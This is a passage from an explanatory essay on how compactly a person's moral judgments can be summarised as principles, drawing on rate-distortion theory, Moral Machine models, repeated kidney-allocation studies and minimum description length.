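| 30 | 10% | 10% |
| 60 | 8% | 10% |

With a penalty of 0.3 percentage points per word, Irene's best list has 30 words and a total of 19 points, 10 for errors and 9 for length. Omar's has 10 words and a total of 15 points, 12 for errors and 3 for length. The two lists average 20 words and an 11% error rate. Giving each person 20 words would use the same number of words but raise the average error rate to 15%. A uniform limit wastes words on Omar, because a short list already predicts his verdicts well.

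Tossing a coin to choose between Irene's 10-word and 30-word lists gives an average length of 20 words and an expected error rate of 15%, compared with 18% for her 20-word list. The 20-word list is therefore never the best choice, whatever the penalty per word. Nagle and colleagues' algorithm plots every candidate by length and distortion and keeps only those on the lower edge of the plot, where no such mixture does better. It then finds the penalty that matches the length limit.

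### How far existing methods fall short

The earlier experiment with strings of zeros and ones let the researchers compute this limit exactly. Most existing methods were well above it. When the question was known, the researchers' own method matched the optimum for one of the seven questions but not on average.

They also tested ordinary language, using ten short texts with four questions each, and the gap was larger there. Even the methods given the question did worse than the best possible compressor without it. The best shortened texts also gave much lower distortion than the full text, with roughly 40% fewer tokens (words or parts of words) when the compressor was not given the question and 70% fewer when it was. So for a fixed decoder, the complete record may not give the best predictions, because it may contain material that interferes with them.

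The 70% saving should be interpreted cautiously, because a compressor that knows both the question and the answer can pick any fragment that makes the model answer correctly, whether or not it explains anything. If the question has only two possible answers, that fragment may be very short. The computed limit correctly measures how well a compressor could have done on those questions, but practical methods have to work without seeing the answers.

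Someone could store a long list of moral principles and show the decoder only the ones relevant to each case, which would give part of the benefit of knowing the question. Kundu and colleagues did something like this when they matched principles to faults. This shortens what the decoder reads each time but not the stored list, so it doesn't help a person who wants to understand Irene from a single page.

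### Computing the limit for principles

Most of the computation goes into measuring d(t,m), because the decoder must run on every candidate text with every question. Mistral 7B, the model in these experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 10^45 possible texts of ten tokens. Nagle and colleagues reduced the number by considering only texts made by deleting tokens from the original. On the strings of zeros and ones, this restriction barely changed the curve.

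Deletion would not work for principles, because deleting parts of a judgment such as "he told his grandmother he loved the sweater: permissible" cannot turn it into a general rule about lies. An experimenter would need to collect candidate principles from people or a language model, and the result would be the best tradeoff only among those candidates.

Testing every possible list of principles takes a long time even when the pool is small. From the earlier menu of 64 principles, one can make 43,745 lists of up to three. Testing each on a hundred cases takes about 4.4 million runs, or 51 days at one run per second. There are about 150 billion lists of exactly ten principles. A partial search could find good lists, but it could not prove that no better one exists. For long stories, Nagle and colleagues used a partial search instead, limited to about 4,000 shortened versions of each text. When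 the question was known, the versions it found were still far better than those from existing methods.

The experimenter would also have to measure distortion on held-out verdicts. With a hundred test cases and an accuracy near 80%, chance moves a list's score up or down by about four percentage points, so luck would considerably inflate the best score among 43,745 lists. The experimenter could choose the lists using some verdicts and score them on others. This would give a fair estimate of their accuracy, but the result would no longer be a theoretical limit.

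### Experiments that vary the length

More recent studies have measured part of such a curve for descriptions of people, though on tasks with no moral verdicts. Ju and colleagues tested profiles of 100, 300 and 400 tokens on LaMP, a set of personalisation tasks that includes classification and writing. Performance on two classification tasks kept improving as the profiles got longer. On the other tasks, it levelled off or got slightly worse beyond 300 tokens.

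*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a way to summarise what a student knows. An encoder reads the student's answers to past questions and writes a summary, from which a decoder predicts whether the student will get new questions right. Accuracy from the summary was usually within about 2% of what the same model reached from the full record, and the gap narrowed as the summaries grew longer. The study of value profiles lacks this direct comparison between demonstrations and written summaries of several lengths.

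Their artificial students also show where the loss comes from, because the experimenters know exactly what each one gets wrong. GPT-4o predicted 98% of answers correctly from a perfect summary, but writing the summary was much harder. One student failed any operation involving the number 6, but the encoder's summary described trouble multiplying by 6 or 7. That description is too narrow about the operation and too broad about the number, so a decoder relying on it would expect the student to get 7 × 3 wrong and 6 + 3 right. An encoder could make the same kind of mistake with Irene by treating her objection to lying to patients as an objection to all lies told by doctors, or to every lie told to the sick.

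Adding more records can also make results worse. In *Less Is Personal*, quality peaked at 98.7 with five records from the user's history and fell by 0.8 points with ten. Over the same range, the share of results that were worse than with no profile rose from 23.2% to 31.7%. Most of this harm doesn't show in the average because better results in other cases offset it. The paper therefore proposes a system trained to decide in each case when to stop adding records. Forcing it to add three more made 35.9% of the results worse and 9.9% better.

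The way an experimenter asks for a shorter text also affects what information the text keeps. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) tested this on image descriptions. Asking a model to be concise made its descriptions more specific on average, while strict length limits could cut them off arbitrarily. Different instructions also produced different levels of specificity at the same length. Principles may not behave like image descriptions, but an experiment that compares lengths by cutting a list off after 30 words could underestimate how good a short list can be.

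### More detail without more agreement

Specificity has mixed effects in studies of rubrics, the written criteria a language model uses to grade answers. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context significantly improved a model's agreement with human graders, though the effect varied by subject and model. A review of related work in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) lists greater complexity as a change that tends to reduce agreement. An example can show the decoder where a vague term applies, but the decoder can also misapply any condition that is added.

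In its main experiment, *Agreement Without Alignment* clarified rubrics without human labels. Different language models then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. The same could happen to Irene's line that a lie is permissible if it "costs nobody else anything". If a model clarified "costs" as "costs money", every decoder might excuse the doctor who hides a diagnosis, even though Irene would not. The encoder can learn which clarification is correct only from Irene's verdicts or her own explanation.

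People also seem to write narrower moral criteria than language models do. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) had three models check whether criteria for moral cases were broadly applicable. On average, they judged that 59.6% of the human-written criteria were, a rate about 21 percentage points lower than for AI-written criteria. The check didn't assess accuracy, and the models may favour criteria written in their own style. But if the difference is real, a language model that writes Irene's principles for her may turn a conviction about particular cases into a general rule she never held.

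## The Moral Machine: a few weights against a flexible predictor

A decoder given only "save the young" and "save the greater number" can't tell what to predict when the choice is between one child and three pensioners. If the code gives each consideration a number, the decoder can add the numbers up. Researchers have tried this on verdicts from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay in its lane or swerve. Whoever is in its path dies. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories.

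The dilemmas vary nine factors. Six are the characters' species, age, gender, fitness, social status and number. The other three are whether saving a group requires the car to swerve, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

### Thirteen choices per person

A full session has thirteen dilemmas, two for each of the six factors about characters and one with characters drawn at random. Visitors can leave early or play again. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each. The website can generate about 26 million distinct dilemmas, not counting the random ones, so each person judged only a tiny fraction of them.

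Awad and colleagues mostly describe the pooled choices. For each factor they calculate the average marginal component effect, which is the difference between the probabilities of sparing characters with and without an attribute, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. For young against elderly characters it is 0.49. Since one side must be spared and the other killed, the principle "spare the young" would match about 75% of the choices in these dilemmas and save 0.18 bits per dilemma compared with a coin toss. The preference for staying in lane is only 0.06, so "don't swerve" would be right 53% of the time and save 0.003 bits.

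These averages don't show whether three quarters of people always spare the young or everyone does so three quarters of the time. Demographic data hardly help to tell people apart. Among the 492,921 visitors who completed a survey, none of six characteristics, including gender, income and religious views, had a sizeable effect on any of the nine preferences. The survey also had sliders on which people could state how much each factor mattered to them. Each person's settings are a code of nine numbers that an experimenter could test against their choices, but the two models below use only the choices.

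The format also restricts what a code can express. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argues from its own studies that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the trolley-type set-up. Even if Irene thinks age should never decide who lives, she still has to click on one side. A model of her choices may correctly give age a weight of zero, but it would do the same for somebody who had never thought about it.

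### One person as a list of weights

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, describe each person by 18 weights. Their model first translates the characters whom a choice would save into counts of abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "non-human". If F(Θ) is the list of counts for an outcome Θ and w is the person's list of weights, the value of the outcome is

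u(Θ) = w · F(Θ),

the sum of each count multiplied by its weight. The probability that the person chooses to swerve is

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U)), where U = u(swerve) − u(stay).

Suppose the car is heading for two dogs and would hit an old man if it swerved. This example uses only three features to keep the sum short, and its weights are invented.

| Feature | Irene's weight | Average weight in her group |
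|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-human | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Old | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With Irene's weights, swerving saves two dogs worth 2.0 together, and staying saves a man worth 0.8. U is 1.2, so the model gives a 77% probability that she swerves. With the group's weights, the two dogs are worth 0.2 together, so U is −0.6 and the probability is 35%.

Doubling all of Irene's weights would leave her trade-offs unchanged but raise the 77% to 92%. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently a person's choices follow those trade-offs. The decoder here is a formula rather than a language model reading a principle, so nobody can dispute what "non-human: 1.0" implies for a case.

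### The prior in place of stated principles

Kim and colleagues estimated the weights from a person's first eight choices. Eight choices between two options have 256 possible patterns, so for a given set of dilemmas they convey at most eight bits. That is far too little information to estimate 18 weights separately. If the thirteen dilemmas come in random order, there is also a 13% chance that neither of the two designed to test age is among the first eight.

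The model fills the gaps with a prior, a description of how weights vary within a group:

w_i ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g).

Here w_i is the list of weights for person i, w^g is the group's average list, and Σ^g records how much people differ on each weight and how the weights are correlated. When a person's verdicts provide little evidence about a weight, the estimate stays near the group's average, though correlations with other weights can move it away. If the weights on infancy and pregnancy have a correlation of 0.8, learning that someone's weight on infancy is one standard deviation above average raises the expected weight on pregnancy by 0.8 standard deviations.

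The prior supplies the knowledge of common opinion that a language model uses when it applies a list of principles, and it has the same weakness. If none of Irene's eight known choices involves an animal, and nothing else about her suggests an unusual view of animals, the model uses the group's 0.1. It then gives her choice to save the dogs a probability of 35%, a loss of 1.5 bits, compared with 0.4 bits under her own weights. If Irene had written her own principles, she could have included the line about animals even though none of her known choices involved one.

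The prior is also long, with 18 averages and 171 variances and covariances for 18 features. Like a list of shared profiles, it adds little to the length of each person's description only when many people share it. Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with 1,287 choices made by 99 people from Denmark.

To test the predictions, the researchers selected 10,000 visitors and drew groups of 4 to 128 people. They fitted the model to each person's first eight choices and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

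- one weight per character or traffic factor, shared by everyone
- one weight per abstract feature, shared by everyone
- separate feature weights for each person, with no group to learn from

The full model and both models with shared weights became more accurate as the group grew. The model without a group did not improve, because its estimates don't use other people's choices. Kim and colleagues attribute the full model's advantage over the model without a group to the group prior, and its advantage over the model with shared feature weights to individual differences. The second comparison does not fully isolate individual differences, because the full model also learns which weights go together. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves and give no percentages in the text.

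The experiment always used eight known verdicts per person. It therefore shows that knowing more about other people improves predictions of an individual, but it doesn't show how quickly predictions improve as one person supplies more verdicts.

In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer on average over dilemmas where the model's estimated probability was near 50%, which suggests they found those dilemmas harder. Many of the model's mistakes are therefore probably on choices that people found close.

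### A neural network as the benchmark

Movva and colleagues compared their readable features with a fine-tuned language model. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) instead compares a short model made of a few moral weights with a neural network. The network can learn almost any pattern in the data without being given a moral theory, so if it predicts much better than the short model, the short model has left something out.

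The data were 12.5 million choices in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The short models have the same form as Kim and colleagues' model but use one set of weights for everyone. The network received the same description of each dilemma and had more than 3,000 adjustable numbers. All the models were fitted to 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Bits saved per choice |
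|---|---|---|---|
| All characters count equally | 1 | 57.1% | 0.06 |
| One weight for humans, one for animals | 2 | 63.0% | 0.11 |
| A weight for each kind of character | 20 | 73.2% | 0.17 |
| The same, plus rules on swerving and illegal crossing | 22 | 76.3% | 0.25 |
| The same, plus six types of dilemma | 28 | 77.1% | not given |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 77.4% | 0.29 |

The last column, calculated here from the paper's normalised Akaike information criterion, compares each model with a coin toss. With so many choices in the data, that criterion is almost exactly twice the average log loss, measured with natural logarithms.

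This curve shows how accuracy changes with the size of a moral code, though for a crowd's verdicts rather than one person's. Most of the achievable accuracy comes from the first 22 weights, but the number of weights added is a poor guide to how much they help. Going from two weights to twenty, which lets the model distinguish a doctor from a homeless person, saves 0.06 bits per choice. Adding the two rules about swerving and crossing illegally saves another 0.07.

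The network needs a lot of data to be useful as a benchmark. It did worse than the short models on small samples and overtook them only above about 100,000 choices. One visitor's thirteen choices are too few to train such a network, so the method works only for patterns that many people share.

### Finding the missing principles

The obvious way to find a missing principle is to look at the dilemmas where the short model's predictions are furthest from what people chose. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, explain why this fails in a large dataset. Let f be the true pattern, g the short model, and y the observed data, which equal f plus random noise with variance σ². Then

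E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

The first term on the right is the error that a better model could remove, and the second is noise. Among millions of distinct dilemmas, a few will have very large noise, and these top the list of errors.

The network's largest error was on a dilemma in which the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. The network predicted that 17% of respondents would let the people die, but 99.4% of the 649 respondents did. In 44 closely similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did. Agrawal and colleagues treat the 99.4% as noise. Ordinary sampling error would move the figure by only one or two percentage points, so the cause is more likely a fault in the records or repeated submissions. In either case, adding a principle to explain the result would have made the model worse.

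They therefore compare the short model with the network's predictions instead of the raw data. This works once the network is close enough to the true pattern that its errors matter less than the noise in the data. The largest disagreements form recognisable groups. In one dilemma from their earlier paper, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in front of the car and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. People saved the woman in 78% of cases and the network predicted 80%, but the 22-weight model predicted 41%. Its combined penalties for swerving and illegal crossing outweighed the extra value it gave the woman over the cat. The model lacked the principle that humans come before animals regardless of who is crossing legally.

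After each comparison, the researchers added new principles to the short model and repeated the process. This time they used 15.2 million choices and tested the models on dilemmas left out of the fitting.

| Model | Accuracy | Bits saved per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% | 0.060 |
| Character weights only | 71.9% | 0.163 |
| Both (22 weights) | 75.6% | 0.241 |
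| Round 1: six types of dilemma | 76.0% | 0.264 |
| Round 2: further types and subtypes | 76.4% | 0.265 |
| Round 3: combinations of two features | 76.4% | 0.276 |
| Round 4: combinations of three features | 76.8% | 0.279 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.279 |

The six types in the first round were humans against animals, old against young, more against fewer, male against female, fat against fit, and high against low status. The second round added types such as pregnant women or doctors against other people, and split age into child, adult and old. The last two rounds combined the types with the signal and the car's direction, such as a car heading for humans who are crossing illegally.

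The additions rank differently on the two measures of distortion. Rounds 1, 2 and 4 each raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and round 3 didn't raise it. By log loss, round 1 closed 58% of the gap to the network and round 3 closed 30%, while the other two closed about 4% and 8%. The combinations in round 3 seldom changed which side the model favoured, but they made its probabilities more realistic.

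The code also became much longer. The final model has 211 weights, and the 189 added ones saved 0.038 bits per choice, with more than half of that saving coming from the first six. An automatic search began with 1,562 features, including every combination of two or three of the basic ones, and discarded the unhelpful ones until 181 remained. These saved 0.250 bits per choice, less than the 28-weight model from round 1. A type such as "old against young" depends on all the characters on both sides at once, so combinations of three basic features cannot express it.

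However, the website's designers also used these six types as templates to generate the dilemmas. The researchers' findings may therefore partly reflect how the dilemmas were built, and the same six principles might help less with accidents in which age, fitness and number vary together.

Agrawal and colleagues call the final model entirely interpretable. Each weight has a readable label, but the weights are hard to interpret separately. The model gives a dog 0.333 and a man 0.339, so someone who read only the character weights would conclude that people value them about equally. The preference for the man comes mostly from a separate weight of 1.034 for being on the human side of a dilemma between humans and animals.

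The researchers also recruited 2,086 people for new experiments testing three of the subtler patterns. One was that people give criminals less priority over animals than they give other humans. When the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, 89% of participants saved an ordinary man over a dog, but 65% saved a criminal over a dog.

The evidence for a second pattern is less clear. On the website, 64% saved a boy who was crossing illegally over an old man, but only 52% did so when each of them was with another man. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking the rule but not the adults with them. Their printed figures for the new experiment show the opposite, with 64% for the boy alone and 71% with the adult. They count the result as support, so the column headings may be swapped.

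### Variation that neither model predicts

The network and the final short model both mispredict 23.2% of the choices. To see how much of this any model could remove, Agrawal and colleagues looked up the majority choice in each dilemma and used it as the prediction. This was right 80.4% of the time. The 24.4% error rate of the 22-weight model therefore has three parts:

| Part of the error | Percentage points |
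|---|---|
| Removed by the network, so due to missing principles | 1.2 |
| Removed only by looking up the majority choice | 3.6 |
| People who chose against the majority in the same dilemma | 19.6 |

The middle part is hard to interpret because the look-up was scored on the same choices it used. If only one person faced a dilemma, the look-up is always right about it. Some of the 3.6 points may come from a pattern the network missed, and the rest comes from this advantage.

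The last part is by far the largest, and adding more principles about the dilemmas cannot reduce it as long as everyone shares the same weights. Suppose Irene is one of the 22% who saved the cat instead of the pregnant woman. The network is wrong about her, although its estimate of how people in general choose is nearly perfect. Her own weights might predict her choice easily, but not if she clicked on the wrong side or would choose differently if asked again. We cannot tell from pooled data which of these is the case.

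The network's accuracy is therefore a benchmark for a short theory of the shared pattern, but it is not an upper limit on how accurately a code for one person can predict that person's choices. Kim and colleagues' individual weights could in principle predict better than the network, but neither study compares the two on the same choices.

The later paper *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* derives a separate list of weights from each person's choices, then averages the lists to decide what the car should do. Suppose seven people in ten give women an extra 0.5 and the other three give them 0.5 less. The average is +0.2, so the car saves the woman whenever the two sides differ only in gender, and the minority loses every such case. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) analyses this problem by measuring how often each group gets its way when the groups disagree.

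Studies of language models have mostly returned to the nine pooled effects. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) calculates these effects for each model's choices and measures their distance from the human averages. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with 10,000 generated dilemmas. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), which studies models that take on different personas, also uses the nine effects. A model can be close to the human averages and still predict individuals poorly. If half of people always spared the young and the other half always spared the old, the average effect of age would be zero. A language model that chose at random would match that average exactly but be wrong about half of each person's choices.

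## Kidney allocation: how much loss is the person's own inconsistency

Asking a person the same question twice helps distinguish an unusual view from a slip. If the two answers differ, no list of principles about the case can predict both, so part of the list's error comes from the person's inconsistency rather than from compression.

In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. For each question, participants read about two patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. Only the order of presentation changed between sessions. In the first study, 15 people compared patients on four features: dependents, years of life gained from the transplant, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. In the second, 40 people compared patients on five features, including obesity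 and years on the waiting list. People changed their answers more often in scenarios they found difficult.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight features per patient. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions, with an average of 45 hours between sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, so each person answered each of those six comparisons six to ten times.

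The six scenarios varied in difficulty. In one of the easiest, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but the other seven features favoured B, who had two dependents, no criminal record and a longer wait. In one of the hardest, four features favoured each patient. People departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and least often in the easy ones. These people were probably more careful than most, since only about a third of those who passed the attention checks completed three sessions.

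### The noise ceiling

Suppose Irene has a settled answer to every case but departs from it with probability e, independently each time, where e is below one half. A decoder with access to all her settled answers would correctly predict the answer she gives with probability 1 − e. No decoder given only the case and her principles can do better, so 1 − e is the noise ceiling.

If we know only how often two sittings disagree, we can work back to e. They disagree when exactly one of the two answers is a slip, so the rate of disagreement is

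d = 2e(1 − e), which gives e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

If Irene disagreed with herself on 15% of repeated cases, that would mean she slips about 8% of the time. No set of principles could then predict her verdicts with more than 92% accuracy. If her verdicts split evenly, no set could provide more than 1 − H(0.08), or about 0.59, bits of information per case.

The 6% to 20% in the kidney study is not a rate of disagreement between two sittings. It is the rate of departure from the commonest answer, which estimates e directly. The ceilings are therefore as follows, again for evenly split verdicts:

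| Departures from the commonest answer | Disagreement between two sittings | Highest accuracy | Most information, bits per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11% | 94% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 18% | 90% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 32% | 80% | 0.28 |

If we mistook the 20% for disagreement between sittings, we would put the ceiling at 89% instead of 80%.

Even the lower ceiling may be slightly too high for hard cases. If someone answered a question ten times by tossing a coin, only 38% of their answers would differ from their most common one, on average, because the tosses also determine which answer is most common.

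The formula also assumes that slips are equally likely in every case, which the kidney results contradict. Suppose Irene never wavers on 70 of a hundred cases and answers the other 30 at random because she has no settled view on them. Two sittings disagree on half of the 30, which is again 15% of all cases. But a decoder can be right about only half of the 30, so the accuracy ceiling is 85%, not 92%. For any disagreement rate d, the ceiling lies between 1 − d and the figure from the formula.

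The ceiling on information moves the other way, rising from an average of 0.59 bits per case to 0.70. A decoder that can tell which cases are close gains a full bit on each of the 70 clear cases and nothing on the 30 close ones. Including a line about where Irene is undecided would therefore improve a principle set's log loss but not its accuracy.

### Scoring a short list against the ceiling

Suppose Irene slips 10% of the time and her three principles match 78% of her verdicts from one sitting. An experimenter who compares this with 100% would conclude that the list gets 22% of her morality wrong. But some of the mismatches are slips, and a few of the matches are slips that happen to agree with a wrong prediction. If the list gives her settled answer in a share q of cases, and slips are equally common whether or not it does, its measured accuracy is

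a = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, so q = (a − e) / (1 − 2e).

Here q is 85%, so the list misses 15% of her settled answers. The uncorrected score overstates the cost of brevity by almost half.

Correcting for Irene's slips raises every list's score and also widens the gap between a short list and a longer one. If a longer list scored 82%, it would match 90% of her settled answers, and its advantage over the short list would be five points instead of four.

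Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, simulated a decision-maker for whom we can estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach. The simulation gives a patient one point for gaining more years than the other patient, one for having any dependents and one for having waited more than six years. It adds random noise, with a standard deviation of one point, to the difference between the two scores. When one patient leads by a point, the simulation picks that patient 84% of the time, and when the scores are level it picks at random. If half of the patients have dependents, half have waited more than six years and no two gain the same number of years, someone who knew the exact rule would predict about 80% of the choices. The paper's model recovered the thresholds for dependents and waiting time and predicted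 76% of the choices. Under those assumptions, most of its errors are due to the noise rather than a failure to learn the rule.

An encoder that tries to fit every verdict will also encode the person's slips. Someone who slips 10% of the time makes about six slips in a session of 60 comparisons. There are about 50 million ways to choose six comparisons out of 60, so recording which six were slips takes about 26 bits. Those bits would bring the training error to zero without predicting anything, and writing them as principles would make predictions worse. A clause such as "unless the patient has two drinks a day and has waited under four years" might fit one slip, but if the same comparison came up again, the clause would be right 10% of the time and the original principle 90%. An encoder can therefore overfit even when all the verdicts come from one person.

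Asking about each case more than once reduces the problem. If the encoder receives the majority of three answers to each case instead of a single answer, a 10% slip rate leaves only 2.8% of the recorded verdicts wrong. But this takes three times as many questions, and it works only if the person's settled answer stays the same throughout.

### Close calls and changes of mind

Keswani and colleagues tested what predicts stability, the share of answers that match a person's most common answer. To measure how difficult a choice was, they fitted a weight for each feature to the person's other choices and calculated how close the two patients' total scores were. People were less stable when the scores were closer, when they took longer to answer, and when they relied on more features. Based on the fitted coefficients, someone who weights four features equally is about eight percentage points less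 stable than someone who weights two equally, other things being equal.

The researchers take these associations as evidence that instability is not just "random noise". That is true if random noise means slips that are equally likely in every decision. But a person with fixed weights and some randomness in each decision would also change more answers when the scores are close. Irene, for example, has a 77% probability of swerving to save the two dogs. If she faced that dilemma twice with the same weights, she would give two different answers more than a third of the time.

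A lasting change of mind should make a person's later answers resemble each other and differ from earlier ones, whereas independent slips produce as much disagreement after an hour as after a week. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart. The correlation between agreement and time apart was only −0.12, so people's judgments seem to have drifted a little, but not much, over a week or so.

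To look for different kinds of change, the researchers divided people at the median twice, by the stability of their answers and by the stability of their fitted models. The 196 people with stable answers tended to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on, and their judgments became easier to compress. Fatigue could explain this, since considering one feature is less work than considering eight, but they may also have been working out what mattered to them. A principle set written from their last session would be a poor guide to their considered views if they were tired, but a better one if they were working out what mattered.

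Another 153 people had both unstable answers and unstable models. The weight they gave each feature appeared to change substantially from session to session. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, which adds up the squared changes between sessions and so can never fall. Weights fitted to 60 noisy choices also vary by chance, so a person who often made mistakes would seem to have changing weights even if their true weights stayed fixed.

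The declining accuracy of old models on new choices is better evidence that people's judgments really changed. For the same 153 people, a neural network trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. The trend was significant for three of the four training sessions. Independent slips would raise the network's error rate but would not make it grow with time.

Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate network on each person's data, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people with stable answers and stable models. Anyone comparing how well two people's moral judgments compress would need to correct for inconsistency first, or the less consistent person would seem to have the more complicated morality.

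Active learning aims to learn someone's principles efficiently by asking mainly about cases where the model is unsure. For a weighted model, these are often the close calls, on which people are least consistent. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the method's effectiveness depends on the model's assumptions and on how much a person's responses vary.

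### Reasoning that a weighted sum misdescribes

A model can reach the noise ceiling and still be wrong about how someone decides. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney and why. Each participant judged three pairs of patients, including two on which many people in Boerstler and colleagues' study had changed their answers.

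Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because they thought one child losing a parent was so terrible that a second child should not tip the decision. Some ignored waiting time until it approached five years, since they had learned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others ranked the features and considered the second only if the patients were close on the first.

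In a weighted sum of the features, each additional dependent or year counts the same, whatever the patient's other features are. Irene's rule might be "choose the parent, and if both or neither have children, choose whoever gains more years". In a weighted sum, enough extra years would outweigh being a parent, which her rule does not allow.

Cousins and colleagues built a model that can represent such rules. It first converts each feature into a score, which may have thresholds and may depend on another feature, and then adds up the scores. They fitted it to each participant's choices in the data from Boerstler and colleagues and compared its accuracy on held-out choices with that of other methods:

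| Model fitted to each person | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% |
| Two-stage rules | 90% | 90% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 86% | 85% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The more faithful description was at most one point more accurate than the weighted sum, well within the variation. This may be partly because there was little room for improvement. If these people were about as consistent as those in the larger study, whose ceilings ranged from 80% to 94%, a model with 90% accuracy is close to the limit. The comparison is rough because the ceilings come from six selected scenarios and the accuracies from a different set of choices.

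The averages don't show how differently the two models can describe one person's judgments. For one participant, the two-stage model correctly predicted 78% of held-out choices and the weighted sum 76%, a negligible difference. Dependents and drinking mattered most in both models. But only the two-stage model showed that the first dependent mattered much more than the second, and that years gained mattered only for patients with no dependents. The weighted sum implies that the person cares about years gained in every case. The two models agree on most comparisons, but they would diverge on a set of cases made up entirely of parents.

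People's own accounts have gaps too. Most interviewees said that assigning weights described their approach well, but none could give exact numbers. In the larger study, participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers relied on few features but reported that more mattered. If they had written their own principles, they would probably have included some that rarely affected their choices.

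### Context missing from the case

The noise ceiling applies to decoders that know only the case and the principles. Someone could object that many supposed slips have reasons behind them, and that a decoder with a richer principle or a fuller description would predict them.

The interviews partly support this objection. Two participants said that dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to make that likely. The comparisons gave the number of dependents but not their ages. If Irene pictures toddlers on Monday and teenagers on Thursday, she may choose the parent the first time and the other patient the second, and both verdicts follow from the principle "give priority to parents of young children". Her verdicts differ because the case omits the children's ages, not because her principle is incomplete. Four participants said they needed more information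 to decide, and Keswani and colleagues note that different assumptions about missing facts could make a person inconsistent.

People can also think of new reasons while deciding. One participant had said that the hours a patient could work should not matter, then used them in a later comparison as a sign of quality of life. Altogether, four of the 20 participants changed an opinion while explaining it. An encoder that treated the later judgment as a slip would discard what the person had just worked out.

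Some instability may come from the format, because participants in the repeated-choice studies had to pick one patient. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) describes hesitation as pervasive in such studies. If Irene believes that two patients have an equal claim, she may pick A one day and B the next without changing her view. The principle "toss a coin when the claims are equal" would describe her exactly but still mispredict about half of those choices.

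The objection cannot apply to every changed answer. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and which side each patient appeared on. If Irene tends to favour the patient on the left, a decoder given the layout could predict some of her changes, but nobody would count that preference among her moral principles. An experimenter could find out how many of the other changes depend on missing context by adding the children's ages to the descriptions, or allowing "equal claim" as an answer, and counting how many answers still change.

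## Exceptions: when a special case is worth writing down

After an experimenter has allowed for Irene's slips and for facts missing from the cases, some of the remaining errors will be convictions that her principles leave out. The encoder could write a clause for each one, but every clause makes the list longer. Minimum description length, a method from information theory and statistics, gives a rule for choosing. It describes the verdicts with a two-part code:

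total length = L(principles) + L(verdicts | principles).

L is a length in bits. The reader applies the principles to every case, and the second part lists the cases where they give the wrong verdict. With two possible verdicts, this list is enough to recover every verdict exactly. The best set of principles has the lowest total length.

A lossy code leaves its errors uncorrected, so somebody has to decide how many bits a reduction in error is worth. A two-part code includes the corrections, so each error adds to the code's length the number of bits needed to correct it.

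### What a clause costs and saves

Suppose Irene's three lines mispredict 6 of her 100 verdicts. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose 6 cases from 100, so identifying them takes about 30 bits. (Stating how many errors there are takes up to 7 more, with or without a new clause.)

Four of the six cases are lies to people who needed the truth, such as the patient with the terminal diagnosis. The encoder could add a clause to the line about lies: "unless the person deceived needs the truth to make a serious decision". Two errors would remain, which take about 12 bits to identify, so the clause would save about 18 bits. But its twelve words take about 50 bits, at four bits a word. For these hundred cases, leaving out the clause and listing the four verdicts as exceptions takes fewer bits.

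With the same error rates over 1,000 cases, the result is different:

| | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to identify the errors without the clause | 30 (6 errors) | 323 (60 errors) |
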